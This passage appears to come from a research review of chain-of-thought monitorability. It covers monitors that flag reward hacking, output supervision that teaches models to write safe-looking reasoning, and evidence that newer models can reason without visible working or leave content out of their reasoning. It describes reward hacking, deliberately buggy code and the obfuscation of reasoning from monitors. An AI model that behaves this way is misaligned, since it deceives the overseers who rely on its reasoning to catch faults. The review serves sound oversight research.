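| Scoring responses | 98% → 100% | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Programming | 62% → 60% | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 87% → 79% | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

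The average gain is 24 points on the intervention score and 42 on the reward-intent score. The difference comes largely from programming, where a program that fails every test doesn't count as a hack. If a model writes "We need to produce buggy solution" and its program then fails every test, the monitor is right to raise an alarm, but the alarm counts as a mistake on the intervention score.

Other false alarms were genuine mistakes by the monitor. When people liked two responses equally, the correct reward favoured a tie. The description of that reward said to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality", which made a reasonable reward sound faulty. The monitor often flagged correctly trained models that repeated this description.

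Like confessions, the method mostly exposes bad behaviour without removing it. It also requires a second training run. A developer who learned that the reward favoured buggy programs would do better to fix the reward, if possible. The method is more useful when the developer can't find a better reward, or wants the model's reasoning to reveal flaws that the description only partly captures.

### Why training on outputs can help or hurt

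Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, studied a different arrangement, in which a monitor grades the model's output but never sees its reasoning. This follows the usual advice for keeping reasoning informative, but they found two ways it can fail. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because the answer depends partly on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

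The reward in Yan and Hewitt's experiment did not include a monitor, so a faulty measure of success was enough to leave the reasoning uninformative. But training on outputs can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. They measured monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when a hint had influenced the answer.

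| Training data | Gain in g-mean², first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types of data | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the comparison somewhat favours the early phase because it uses the best score from the first 300 steps. Adding a final stage of instruction-following data raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. Monitorability didn't reliably improve with task performance, and in some domains the two moved in opposite directions.

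The gains were linked to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt, with no sign that the models had come to rely more on their written reasoning. This helps to reconcile the results with Yan and Hewitt's. A model that pays more attention to the prompt is more likely to mention a hint there, but this habit doesn't expose a faulty reward, which isn't in the prompt. A developer could therefore see good scores on tests with hints and still miss the kind of cheating that Yan and Hewitt produced.

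Some rewards for reasoning may also be safer than others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses Kaufmann and colleagues' distinction between rewards that conflict with the reward for the output and rewards that don't. If hacking earns a high reward, penalising any mention of it gives the model an incentive to hack without mentioning it. Rewarding clear prose doesn't create that conflict, so it is probably less dangerous than training against a monitor that looks for hacks.

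### Visible reasoning in the newest models

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls the ability to read a model's reasoning useful but fragile, and urges developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

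In AISI tests reported by the Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI found in November that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Developers can therefore make reasoning less visible without grading it, and keeping a monitor out of training does not prevent this.

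In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In AISI's more recent tests, newer models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without being told to.
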